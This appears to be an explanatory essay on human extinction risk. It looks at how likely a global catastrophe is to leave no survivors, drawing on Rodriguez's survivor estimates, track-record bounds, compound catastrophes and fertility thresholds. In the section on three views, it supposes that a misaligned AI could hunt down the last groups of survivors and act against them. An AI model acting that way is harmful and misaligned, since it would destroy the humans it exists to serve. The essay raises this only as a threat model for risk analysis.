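# How hard it is to kill the last humans, and what that does to rankings of extinction risk

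## What extinction means and why the last survivors matter

Human extinction is the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*. The dodo likewise became extinct when the last dodo died, as Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*. People live on every continent, on islands days from the nearest port and, for months at a time, in submarines under the sea, so a disaster could kill several billion of them without causing extinction. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a disaster is to kill the rest as well.

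Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish it from the loss of the ability to reproduce. If the only survivors were a thousand people past childbearing age, humanity would not yet be extinct, although it would die out with them without some technical remedy. Delayed extinction means that the survivors of a catastrophe die out years or centuries later. Some forecasting studies use a looser proxy for extinction, such as fewer than 5,000 people alive, so they count humanity as extinct even if some people survive.

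### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. The research review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of deaths equal to 10 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, so it meets only the first threshold. From here on, "global catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population.

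An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

The three terms often overlap, but each can apply where another does not. A famine that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but if the survivors recovered over a few centuries, it would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and it need not involve mass death. Extinction could also happen without a global catastrophe, if some change in the environment killed no one early but held births below replacement for long enough that the species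 died out.

Greaves also describes extinctions that would not be existential catastrophes. Humanity must end eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, and an ending that late would take away nothing that anyone could have kept. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve into a different species with the same capacities for thought and feeling. She therefore includes the word "premature" in her extinction-based definition and refers to intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth instead of a single biological species. Neither exception applies to a disaster in the next century or two that leaves no people and no successors.

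### Why the last survivors matter

Much of the interest in the last survivors goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare three outcomes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts them as follows: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. The step from the first outcome to the second adds four times as many deaths as the step from the second to the third. But Parfit thought the last step was the greater loss, because survivors can rebuild and have descendants, possibly for a very long time.

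Most people do not share that judgement at first. Schubert and colleagues surveyed samples of the British and American public. Among participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent of the British and 19 per cent of the Americans judged the last step, from near-extinction to extinction, to be the greater. A short text about long-term consequences raised the British figure to 50 per cent, and a description of a very long and very good future raised it to 77 per cent. The low starting figure seems to arise largely because people focus on the immediate deaths, and near-extinction causes almost as many of those as extinction does.

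A survey cannot show whether Parfit was right. His conclusion follows easily if the value of the future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but less easily on views that give little weight to people who would otherwise never exist, or that care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. Other objections concern the survivors. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can stay alive and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. Humans are not yet extinct in this case, but she doubts that this would comfort anyone who worries about extinction. On Parfit's reasoning too, the last survivors matter mainly for what can come after them, so it is not enough to ask whether anyone survives the catastrophe itself.

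People who disagree about how bad extinction would be can still work together on estimating how likely it is, because the two questions are separate.

### Two factors

For a hazard that first causes a global catastrophe, the probability of extinction over a stated period is a product:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(nobody survives | catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the conditional extinction probability, which is the chance that nobody survives given that a catastrophe of a stated kind has happened. The equation is the multiplication rule for probabilities, and it holds whether or not the two factors have causes in common. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses three factors, splitting the first into the chance that something goes wrong and the chance that it then grows to a global scale.

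The second factor, the chance that a catastrophe leaves no survivors, can change which hazard is more likely to cause extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hazard has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and that such a catastrophe would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving no survivors. Its extinction probability is 1 in 100,000. Suppose that another hazard has only a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but that such a catastrophe would have a 1 in 10 chance of leaving no survivors. Its extinction probability is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than that of the first hazard.

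Researchers also disagree about the first factor, such as the chance of a nuclear war. But two people who agree on that chance can still give estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of a thousand if they disagree about the survivors' chances. The dispute described below is about the second factor.

The probability of extinction given a catastrophe depends on how severe the catastrophe is assumed to be. Suppose an event killing at least 10 per cent of humanity has a 1 in 10 chance, an event killing at least 99 per cent has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The probability of extinction is then 1 in 1,000 given the milder event and 1 in 10 given the harsher one. Two forecasters who agree on all these chances could seem to disagree because each quotes a different conditional probability. The probability also depends on when one checks for survivors, since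 a group that lasts thirty years may not last three hundred.

The product also leaves out routes to extinction that involve no catastrophe, such as a long shortfall of births. A complete account adds the probability of those routes as a separate term.

### How many people a percentage leaves

World population was about 8.3 billion in July 2026, according to JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a note from a Japanese government research centre. The calculations below start from that figure.

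| Share of humanity that dies | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 830 million |
| 99 per cent | 83 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 830,000 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,300 |

A catastrophe that killed 90 per cent of people would leave more than twice the present population of the United States. One that killed 99 per cent would leave 83 million, which is less than the difference between two estimates of how many people are alive now. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month, roughly 100 million below the 8.3 billion used here. The number of survivors falls to that of a small town only at the bottom of the table.

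Going from 99.9999 per cent of people dead to everyone dead is harder than it looks. If each person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, the number of survivors would almost always fall within 300 of 8,300, and the chance of no survivors would be negligible. For an even chance that everybody died, each person's chance of surviving would have to be about 1 in 12 billion. A hazard that kills everyone therefore needs some way of reaching the people whom a hazard that kills 99 per cent would miss, and being somewhat larger is not enough. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue similarly that a hazard that kills 99.9999 per cent must already have a way of reaching essentially everyone, so the analysis of how hazards reach people applies to it too, even though some people survive.

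In reality, people's chances of survival are linked. The crew of a submarine lives or dies together, and the people of an island or a mountain valley very often do too. A single cause may also destroy many such groups at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. When that can happen, having many groups gives much less protection than their number suggests. The percentages also don't show where the survivors are. If 8,300 people live in one valley, they have neighbours, partners and a division of labour. If they were spread evenly over the Earth's land, each would have about 18,000 square kilometres, an area a little smaller than Wales, and most would never meet another person.

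### Three ways to finish a species

A catastrophe can kill everyone at once, leave nowhere habitable, or leave too few people to continue.

A hazard can kill everyone at once only if it reaches everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. The danger may be present everywhere people could be, as the radiation from a gamma-ray burst (an intense flash from an exploding or colliding star) might be. People may carry it with them, as they carry a disease. Or somebody may deliberately try to reach every group.

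A hazard that leaves nowhere habitable kills by damaging the environment people depend on. A large asteroid may kill a modest share of humanity on the day it strikes, then raise enough dust to darken the sky and stop crops from growing for years. Whether anyone survives depends on whether food stores outlast the darkness and whether crops still grow somewhere, so a hazard's duration can matter as much as its severity.

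The slowest route to extinction leaves people alive, with air to breathe and food to eat, but too few of them or too badly equipped to last. The minimum number needed is a question for biology and demography. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the loss of abilities as well as numbers. A civilisation that collapses and never fully recovers might persist for hundreds or thousands of years, until a shock that an advanced society could easily have averted wipes it out.

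One event can take more than one of these routes. A nuclear war could end the species through years of cold and failed harvests, or some people could survive on the remaining farmland but be unable to rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh also notes that a world damaged by nuclear war might lack the means to deflect an asteroid.

### Blind hazards and agents that search

Dust, heat and viruses do not target people, so anyone outside their reach survives by accident. If a hazard is neither present everywhere nor carried by people, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the chance of it reaching everyone negligible. To kill everyone, even a disease that people carry would have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and groups with almost no outside contact.

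An agent that wants nobody left can look for survivors, anticipate where they will hide, respond to their plans and return to places it has already searched. If 100 separate groups each have a 5 per cent chance of living through a blind hazard, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is about 0.6 per cent. If a searcher hunts the same 100 groups instead, each might have a 90 per cent chance of escaping discovery in any one year. Each group is then much safer in the first year than under the blind hazard, but if the searcher persists for fifty years, the chance that it finds every group is about 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they assume that no new groups form. A blind hazard that covers the whole planet can be just as thorough, because a single cause can then kill all the groups, however many there are.

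Even when people cause a catastrophe deliberately, there may be no one hunting down the survivors. Terrorists might release an engineered virus to do harm, but it would then spread like any other virus, with no one directing it toward the people it had missed. People who want to wipe out humanity also tend to plan to spare some group. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve-agent attacks in the 1990s, wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. Humanity would therefore have survived even if the cult had succeeded.

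### Three views of the second factor

Some researchers think that almost any disaster would leave enough survivors for humanity to continue; ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined. Others reply that the survivors could still die out afterwards, from hunger, isolation, small numbers or a second disaster. Still others treat a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend) as the exception, because it could search for the last groups and act against them. The next three sections set out these views, and later sections cover the points of dispute: how few survivors would be enough, where they could survive, and what disease, darkness, heat, the physical destruction of the planet and a misaligned AI could do to them.

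## The view that almost any disaster leaves survivors

Luisa Rodriguez argues in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* that the survivors of a civilisational collapse would probably not die out, because they would live in many places under different conditions. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that she later joined, says in its interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

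Rodriguez defines civilisational collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government) being down at once for more than six months. She judges how likely such a collapse is to end in extinction within about a generation. She leaves out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation, so her judgements do not cover slower extinction. She works through three cases, starting from a world population of 8 billion.

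| Share of humanity that dies | People left | Other damage | Example | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | A limited pandemic | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

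### Half of humanity dead

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse if half of humanity died but the roads, power lines and climate stayed as they were. Most of the experts she interviewed agreed. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild civilisation from scratch, is among those who expect a collapse in that case. Rodriguez still assumes a collapse and asks how people would eat.

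The food in shops, warehouses and grain stores would feed billions of people for only several months to a year. She expects people to compete violently for it, and perhaps 10 to 100 million to survive. The remaining supplies could last them between a year and a decade or more. She calls this time the grace period, a term she takes from Dartnell. It matters to her argument because survivors who have never farmed could use it to learn.

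Many people already know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez puts the number of subsistence farmers at 1 to 2 billion and assumes that at least a tenth of them would keep the land and supplies they need, which leaves more than 50 million people able to feed themselves. As many as 3.7 million Americans call themselves preppers, or people who prepare for disasters, but she estimates that only 1 per cent of them could live without shops for years. Among survivors with no experience of farming or foraging, she guesses that 5 to 25 per cent could meet their basic needs while they learned.

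Rodriguez reports some historical evidence against her own view. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died slowly in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, although the Inuit had done so for millennia. Other European expeditions starved in Florida and Australia, where food was much easier to find. Rodriguez replies that survivors today would have lighters, tarpaulins, fishing rods and books. She looked in a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the explorers, and found almost all of it or a close substitute. This is only a partial answer, because people who have read about hunting may still fail at it, but subsistence farmers already know how to feed themselves.

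Once stored food ran out, the land would limit how many people could live. Rodriguez cites estimates of about 10 million if everyone hunted and gathered with very simple tools, and up to 3 billion if they farmed by hand and ate mostly plants. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, is more pessimistic about food, though he also thinks extinction by this route is very improbable. In a comment on Rodriguez's post, he says starving people might wipe out the animals and plants that are good to eat, so the land would support fewer hunter-gatherers than it once did. He adds that if far more people survived than the land could feed, and they shared the food fairly equally, everyone would starve. Rodriguez expects armed groups to hoard supplies instead, which would be terrible for everyone else but would leave some people with food.

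### Ninety per cent dead, and 99.99 per cent

In the 90 per cent case, the cold makes farming much harder. Rodriguez expects the cooling to last ten years at most and to be uneven, so crops would still grow in places such as New Zealand and Australia. Until the climate recovered, people elsewhere could fish or grow food by methods that need less warmth and rain. Leftover supplies would again last from about a year to a decade or more, though probably nearer a year, because people would use them up while fighting over them. She thinks hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people would survive, and even the lower figure is far from extinction.

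She also considers whether the survivors might kill each other off. She thinks conventional weapons could not kill 800 million people, and that a group that could barely feed itself would struggle to use nuclear or biological weapons against people all over the world. She is less sure of this if only one region stayed habitable, since a single attack might then reach everyone. Having enough food would not guarantee peace, because people also fight for revenge or power.

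In her worst case, 800,000 people remain. The scarcest supplies would last them at least 50 years if nothing spoiled, so the grace period depends on how long food and fuel keep. Distance also becomes a problem in this case, because if the survivors lived in bands of ten, each band would be too small to continue the species alone. She roughly estimates that a band would have to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire to meet another, and a group of 100 would have to cross one the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would draw people to the same places, and survivors could signal with fires or radios. She assumes that they would want to meet, but one of her main uncertainties is whether fear of infection would keep them apart.

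Droughts, storms and disease might then reduce the population to tens of thousands. Rodriguez doubts that they would kill everyone, because natural disasters are regional. In 1931, the deadliest year for natural disasters in the last century, they killed over 3.5 million people, just under 0.2 per cent of humanity. She says the extra obstacles in this case raise her estimate of the probability of extinction by 10 to 20 per cent over the 90 per cent case. It is unclear whether she means percentage points, which would be a large increase, or 10 to 20 per cent of an already small probability.

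In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez considers whether survivors might fight for so long that they failed to plant crops in time. She says past conflicts have petered out when basic needs went unmet, and she knows of no counterexample. Some groups might still fight until they starved, but it would be very strange if every group in the world did.

### Where extinction becomes more likely than not

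Rodriguez's best guess is that the chance of extinction passes 50 per cent when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. With so few people left, she thinks failed harvests and chance disasters could plausibly kill the remaining groups.

This is a fairly cautious guess. In the interview she pictures 80,000 survivors as groups of about 5,000 in different places, and says that a single group of around 300 could rebuild the species. If the fates of those 16 groups were independent, each would need about a 96 per cent chance of dying out for extinction to be 50 per cent likely. For 8,000 people in eight groups of 1,000, the figure is about 92 per cent. To put the turning point where she does, she must think that small groups are very fragile or that their fates are linked.

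These verdicts are one researcher's judgements, which she calls a first step. She reports spending 5 to 10 hours on whether people could feed themselves after the mildest catastrophe, and about an hour on whether 800,000 people could withstand natural shocks. Her calculations about survivor groups are useful partly because readers can substitute their own numbers.

### Eight million survivors

Suppose that 99.9 per cent of people die, leaving 8 million, and that every group of survivors has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each group. For n groups:

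P(all die) = 0.99ⁿ

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | About 1 in 10³⁵ |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | About 45 per cent |
| 1 million | 8 | About 92 per cent |

Rodriguez doubts the high figures at the bottom of the table, because she finds it implausible that a million people would have a 99 per cent chance of leaving no survivors. A group of a million contains a hundred groups of 10,000. If each of those had a 99 per cent chance of dying out and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all hundred would be only 37 per cent. Anyone who puts that chance at 99 per cent is therefore assuming that each group is even more likely to die out, or that the groups' fates are strongly linked.

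The result also depends heavily on the chance of death assigned to each group. In Rodriguez's worst case, 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and a 99 per cent chance of death per group again gives a 45 per cent chance of extinction. She would put the chance of death for a group of that size at no more than 90 per cent, and at 90 per cent the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is more accurate.

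### Dangers that the groups share

All of these results assume that each group's chance of survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez acknowledges that the more closely the groups' fates are linked, the more her calculation understates the chance of extinction. Some link is likely, because a nuclear winter would affect every group to some degree, a severe disaster could strike a whole region, and survivors everywhere might suffer the same shock and distrust.

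Now add a 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that kills every group, however well it was doing. For the 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0103

That is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 3,000, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. For 8,000 groups of 1,000, the chance rises from practically zero to 1 in 100, and adding more groups could not lower it further. For eight groups of a million, it stays at about 92 per cent, because they would probably all have died even without the common cause.

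Uncertainty about the groups' prospects has a similar effect, even if no single event kills them all. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that each of the 800 groups has a 99 per cent chance of dying, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that harsher conditions raise this to 99.99 per cent. Each group's average chance of dying rises only from 99 to 99.1 per cent. But the chance of extinction rises to about 9 per cent, because all 800 groups would probably die under the harsher conditions.

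The view therefore depends on how far groups of survivors share the same dangers. Rodriguez's argument is very strong against dangers that kill one group or a few neighbouring ones, such as a contaminated well or a local drought. It is much weaker against a disease that spreads between groups, a worldwide failure of harvests or an agent that hunts survivors down. It is also weaker if the survivors end up close together. Rodriguez accepts that a single natural shock could plausibly kill everyone if nearly all of them lived in one part of Australia.

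Bands of ten must find each other to survive in the long run, but groups that meet can infect or attack one another, which makes their fates less independent. Larger groups can stay apart if Rodriguez is right that 1,000 people have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the world.

Defenders of the view can fairly ask what common cause would kill fishers, hill farmers and desert herders alike. The 1 per cent in the example is only an assumption. Rodriguez finds it extremely difficult to think of a catastrophe that would do the same damage, leave the same supplies and change the climate equally everywhere. People in one region might survive even if people in another could not.

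### The argument from humanity's track record

Humanity's long survival is evidence of a different kind, because it does not depend on guesses about groups of survivors. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use it to estimate the greatest risk that natural hazards could plausibly pose. They assume the same small chance of extinction, μ, in every year. The chance of surviving for t years is then:

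P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

The higher the yearly extinction rate μ, the less likely a long survival is. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its close extinct relatives, has lasted about 2 million years. If μ were 1.15 in a million, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, the genus would have had only a 1 in 10 chance of lasting that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below this.

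A shorter record or a stricter test gives a looser bound. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a bound of 1 in 87,000 a year. Ruling out only the rates that would make 200,000 years of survival a one-in-a-million event loosens the bound to 1 in 14,000. The 2-million-year record is the most generous choice, because several species of *Homo* died out during that time while the genus continued. One cited estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well below both bounds for *Homo sapiens* but slightly above the bound for the genus.

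The record might also mislead, because only a species that survived can look back on its survival. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias less than doubles the bounds, however rare the step is. In a very dangerous world, the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually early and so would have a short record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the bias becomes severe only if early science was almost impossible and late science almost guaranteed, which they consider implausible.

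The bound applies to the chance that a natural catastrophe happens and kills everyone. When a kind of catastrophe is frequent, the bound also limits the chance that any one occurrence would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur about every 17,000 years. If that is right, and if natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, on average fewer than 1 in 50 such eruptions would end the species. By another estimate, these eruptions are about 65 times rarer, in which case humanity's survival is little evidence of how deadly they are.

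### Whether modern societies are more fragile

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) objects that natural hazards may have stayed much the same while the people exposed to them have changed. For most of history, a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have harmed almost nobody, but today it could damage power grids. A disease that once killed an isolated population and left no trace for archaeologists could now spread around the world. Even a small asteroid might start a nuclear war if a government mistook the explosion for an attack. Baum also imagines a future in which nobody practises subsistence farming, so that a collapse could kill everyone. Rodriguez's estimates would then have to change, because they rely most on subsistence farmers.

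Defenders can reply that much of this concerns the collapse of civilisation, which Baum thinks is important in its own right. A solar storm that destroyed the power grid would be a disaster for cities, but it would do no direct harm to a farmer who has never had electricity. The fragility of modern systems could cause extinction only if it endangered people who depend very little on them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already considered part of the objection, as Baum acknowledges. They calculate how much modern conditions would need to have increased a natural risk for it to reach a given level. Someone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern life has multiplied the risk by at least 14 on their most cautious bound, or 870 on their most optimistic. A factor of 870 is hard to believe, but 14 is less so, given how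 far and quickly people now travel.

Some modern changes also make extinction less likely. There are far more people than for most of prehistory, and they live in more places. Baum accepts that this may have lowered the risk from some hazards, and that natural hazards nobody could survive must be very rare. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the 1 in 870,000 bound alongside Baum's caution, which is reasonable because the bound is good evidence about hazards that threaten people much as they always did, but weaker evidence about those that modern life has made worse.

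Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the track record is not similarly reassuring about dangers people have created. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, his estimate would put the extinction risk that year at more than four times their most cautious bound. For nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, the case that some people would survive has to rest on arguments like Rodriguez's, about how many groups would remain and what could kill them all.

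## The view that survivors could still die out

Rodriguez considers only roughly the first generation after a collapse, but other researchers think the survivors' worst dangers could come later. Sienicki and Sienicki note that avoiding extinction for a set period is different from avoiding it in the long run.

Few people have studied whether the survivors of a catastrophe would die out. *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, says that researchers have examined catastrophes and how to prevent them but have neglected what happens to the survivors. There is evidence for several of the steps by which survivors might die out, but nobody has shown that each step would lead to the next and end in extinction.

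### A second shock before numbers recover

A small population stays in danger until it has grown, so its chance of dying out depends heavily on how fast it recovers. As a made-up example, suppose that 8,000 survivors face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a shock that would kill them all, and that they would be safe from these shocks once they numbered 80,000. If they grew by 1 per cent a year, they would need about 230 years to reach 80,000, and the chance of dying out first would be 21 per cent. If they grew by only 0.1 per cent a year, they would need about 2,300 years, and the chance would be 90 per cent.

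Longrich (2020) notes in *Will humans go extinct?* that humans would find it hard to recover from a population crash because they have long generations and few offspring. He thinks slow breeding doomed the mammoths once people hunted them.

A society that has already suffered may also be less able to withstand a new shock. Luke Kemp gives an example in his chapter on ecological breakdown and human extinction in *The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023). The Mayan city-state of Caracol showed few signs of breakdown during one drought, but another, similar drought coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The biggest difference seems to have been that war and inequality were already dividing the city when the crisis came. This is reasonable evidence that earlier damage makes a later shock worse, but much weaker evidence about extinction, since the Maya still live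 in the region.

### Several hazards at once

Kemp, who also led the 2022 paper *Climate Endgame*, doubts that any single hazard would directly cause human extinction. If extinction did happen, he expects ecological collapse would be one of several causes. Each of the five great mass extinctions had a mixture of causes, and climate change is one of the few things they had in common.

He illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO begins spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which raises international tension. A nuclear war follows, and the spraying stops. A few billion people live through the nuclear winter, but the planet then warms by 4.5°C within decades. Fish stocks have already shrunk, migrating animals spread new diseases, and an altered virus has escaped from a laboratory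 that its staff evacuated just before the war. Survivors try to restart industry, but earlier generations have burned the coal and oil that were easy to reach. The last human dies near Dunedin in New Zealand, one of the countries where Rodriguez expects crops to keep growing.

The story shows how one disaster could remove the means of coping with the next. But it goes from a few billion survivors to a single dying woman with only hunger, disease and failed industry in between. It does not explain how the last remote groups die, which is the step in dispute. Kemp says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could end humanity, because nobody has done a comprehensive scientific assessment.

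Kemp is more forceful when he criticizes other people's reassurances. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked whether climate change would make the whole Earth uninhabitable or large-scale farming impossible, and concluded that it would do neither. Kemp objects that neither question is the same as whether climate change could lead to extinction. He is right, because people could die out on a planet where farming was still possible. The objection applies less to Rodriguez, since two of her three cases combine mass death with cold and ruined infrastructure.

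Ecological damage could also outlast the disaster that caused it. Kemp cites the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not return to its present size even if temperatures fell back to today's level. Ecosystems can also change abruptly, as when algae take over a coral reef, and larger ones seem to collapse faster. If fisheries or pollinators failed to recover, survivors who had planned for ten bad years might face a hundred. Ecologists have documented sudden shifts in particular ecosystems, but a lasting, worldwide loss of food is only a hypothesis. Longrich replies that people eat thousands of species of plants and animals, and that the animals that outlived the dinosaurs rarely relied on a single kind of food.

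### A double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) works through one such combination in more detail. The scenario starts with stratospheric aerosol injection, the sunlight-reflecting method in Kemp's story. The particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within about five years, so someone must keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, computer simulations suggest that the world would warm by about 2°C a decade, ten times the rate in 2013. The warming would continue until temperatures reached what they would have been without the spraying.

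Any society able to continue the spraying would have a strong reason to do so, so Baum and colleagues suppose that a pandemic or a nuclear war ends that ability. If many countries were involved, that first disaster would have to be enormous, because any surviving industrial country could continue the spraying. They judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been large enough.

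The survivors of such a disaster would probably live in isolated farming regions, where they would have to work the land by hand as their fuel and fertiliser ran out. A few days of extreme heat while crops are seeding can ruin a harvest, but heat waves do not strike every region every year, so stored food and trade would help. Rapid warming would be harder to deal with, because farmers might not know what to plant each year or might not have the right seed. In the worst case, no available crop would suit the conditions of a whole growing season. Baum and colleagues say they cannot rule out extinction, though they think the survivors might adapt and rebuild.

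Climate models support the prediction of rapid warming. The paper describes the rest as an exploratory sketch, because there is "virtually zero understanding" of how well a collapsed society would cope. The danger also exists only in a world that has come to depend on the spraying. A second disaster does not always make things worse, either. Soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet as the sprayed particles fell out, although Baum and colleagues warn that sudden cooling followed by rapid warming could be just as hard to survive.

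*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) assesses the same method. According to Kemp's summary in his own chapter, it concludes that the spraying might make the middling outcomes milder than those of climate change but would make the worst ones worse.

### Lost skills and isolated groups

People who waited out a catastrophe in a bunker might not know how to feed themselves when they came out. Baum and colleagues expect rural communities far from the disaster to do better. Even there, tools would wear out, and a group of a few hundred might include nobody who could smelt iron or repair a pump. If the only person who knew a craft died before teaching it, the next generation would have to manage without it. This need not be fatal, since people lived without metal for most of prehistory, but it would be if the modern tools failed before anyone had learned to live there without them.

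Survivors might also fight one another. Kemp cites studies suggesting that climate change can trigger or worsen conflict where government is weak and ethnic groups are divided. But those studies cover existing states, and nobody knows how far their findings apply to scattered groups of survivors. Groups that kept apart would have no one to help them after a failed harvest.

The Neanderthals may have been in a similar position. According to Kemp, they were few in number, had little genetic diversity, had weaker social networks than *Homo sapiens*, and went through repeated population collapses. Researchers still dispute why they died out. The leading suggestions are climate change and competition from *Homo sapiens*, a kind of rival that human survivors would not have.

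An isolated group's survival also depends on luck in how many children its members have. The usual replacement level of 2.1 children per woman ignores this luck. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) set out to include it in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* and found, as Fortune (2025) reports, that a population needs at least 2.7 children per woman to reliably avoid long-term extinction. They also wrote that almost everyone's family lineage in developed countries will eventually end. A lineage is one person's descendants, so a population can last while most of its lineages end, just as a town can stay the same size while surnames disappear from it.

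In a simplified model where each person leaves one surviving child on average and does not need to find a partner, a group of 100 has about an even chance of dying out within 300 generations, or roughly 7,500 years. Bad luck with births would therefore take a very long time to end any group that was not already tiny.

### If industry never returns

Survivors who got through all of this might still never rebuild an industrial society. Baum and colleagues argue that such a population would probably be small and more vulnerable to later catastrophes. If nothing else killed it, the Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable in about five billion years, though a society with advanced technology might have settled elsewhere in space by then. People confined to the Earth will almost certainly die out eventually, but we can't tell from this whether they have centuries left or millions of years.

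Longrich replies that *Homo sapiens* has already lasted more than 250,000 years, through ice ages, eruptions and pandemics, and could easily last as long again. The track-record bounds give a rough check. If survivors without industry faced a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, their chance of dying out within 1,000 years would be about 0.1 per cent. At 1 in 14,000, the loosest of the bounds, it would be about 7 per cent. Over a million years, the chance would be 68 per cent at the lower risk, and extinction would be practically certain at the higher one.

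These risks may not apply to survivors of a catastrophe. Prehistoric people knew how to live where they were, and the animals and plants they ate had not just been through a global disaster. But survivors today would have domesticated crops, livestock, scrap metal and books. Which differences matter more would depend on the catastrophe.

It would also matter how soon industry returned. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a post on an online forum, divides the future into stages, from a short-term struggle for survival through preindustrial and industrial societies to the settlement of space, and considers the transitions between them. For the preindustrial stage alone, let e be the yearly chance of extinction and r the yearly chance of regaining industry. If both stay constant, then:

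P(extinction before industry returns) = e / (e + r)

Suppose that survivors take 10,000 years on average to regain industry, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, the chance that they die out first is about 1 per cent. With a risk of 1 in 14,000, it is about 42 per cent. If industry can never return, extinction is eventually certain at either rate.

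The argument is therefore strongest if something makes industry permanently impossible, and the usual candidate is a lack of easily reached coal and oil. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper on looking for signs of technology beyond the Earth, describes a possible catastrophe that destroys too much knowledge and infrastructure for large-scale technology to recover. It also describes one after which people keep enough of both to recover quickly, and notes that past societies have often survived disasters by becoming less technological for a time. Recovery would not end the danger, because an industrial society could cause a new catastrophe.

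### If births stop or keep falling

Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate how long humanity would take to die out from a shortage of births alone. They use US Census Bureau figures for 2019 and 2024 to find what share of each age group was still alive five years later, and assume these survival rates never change.

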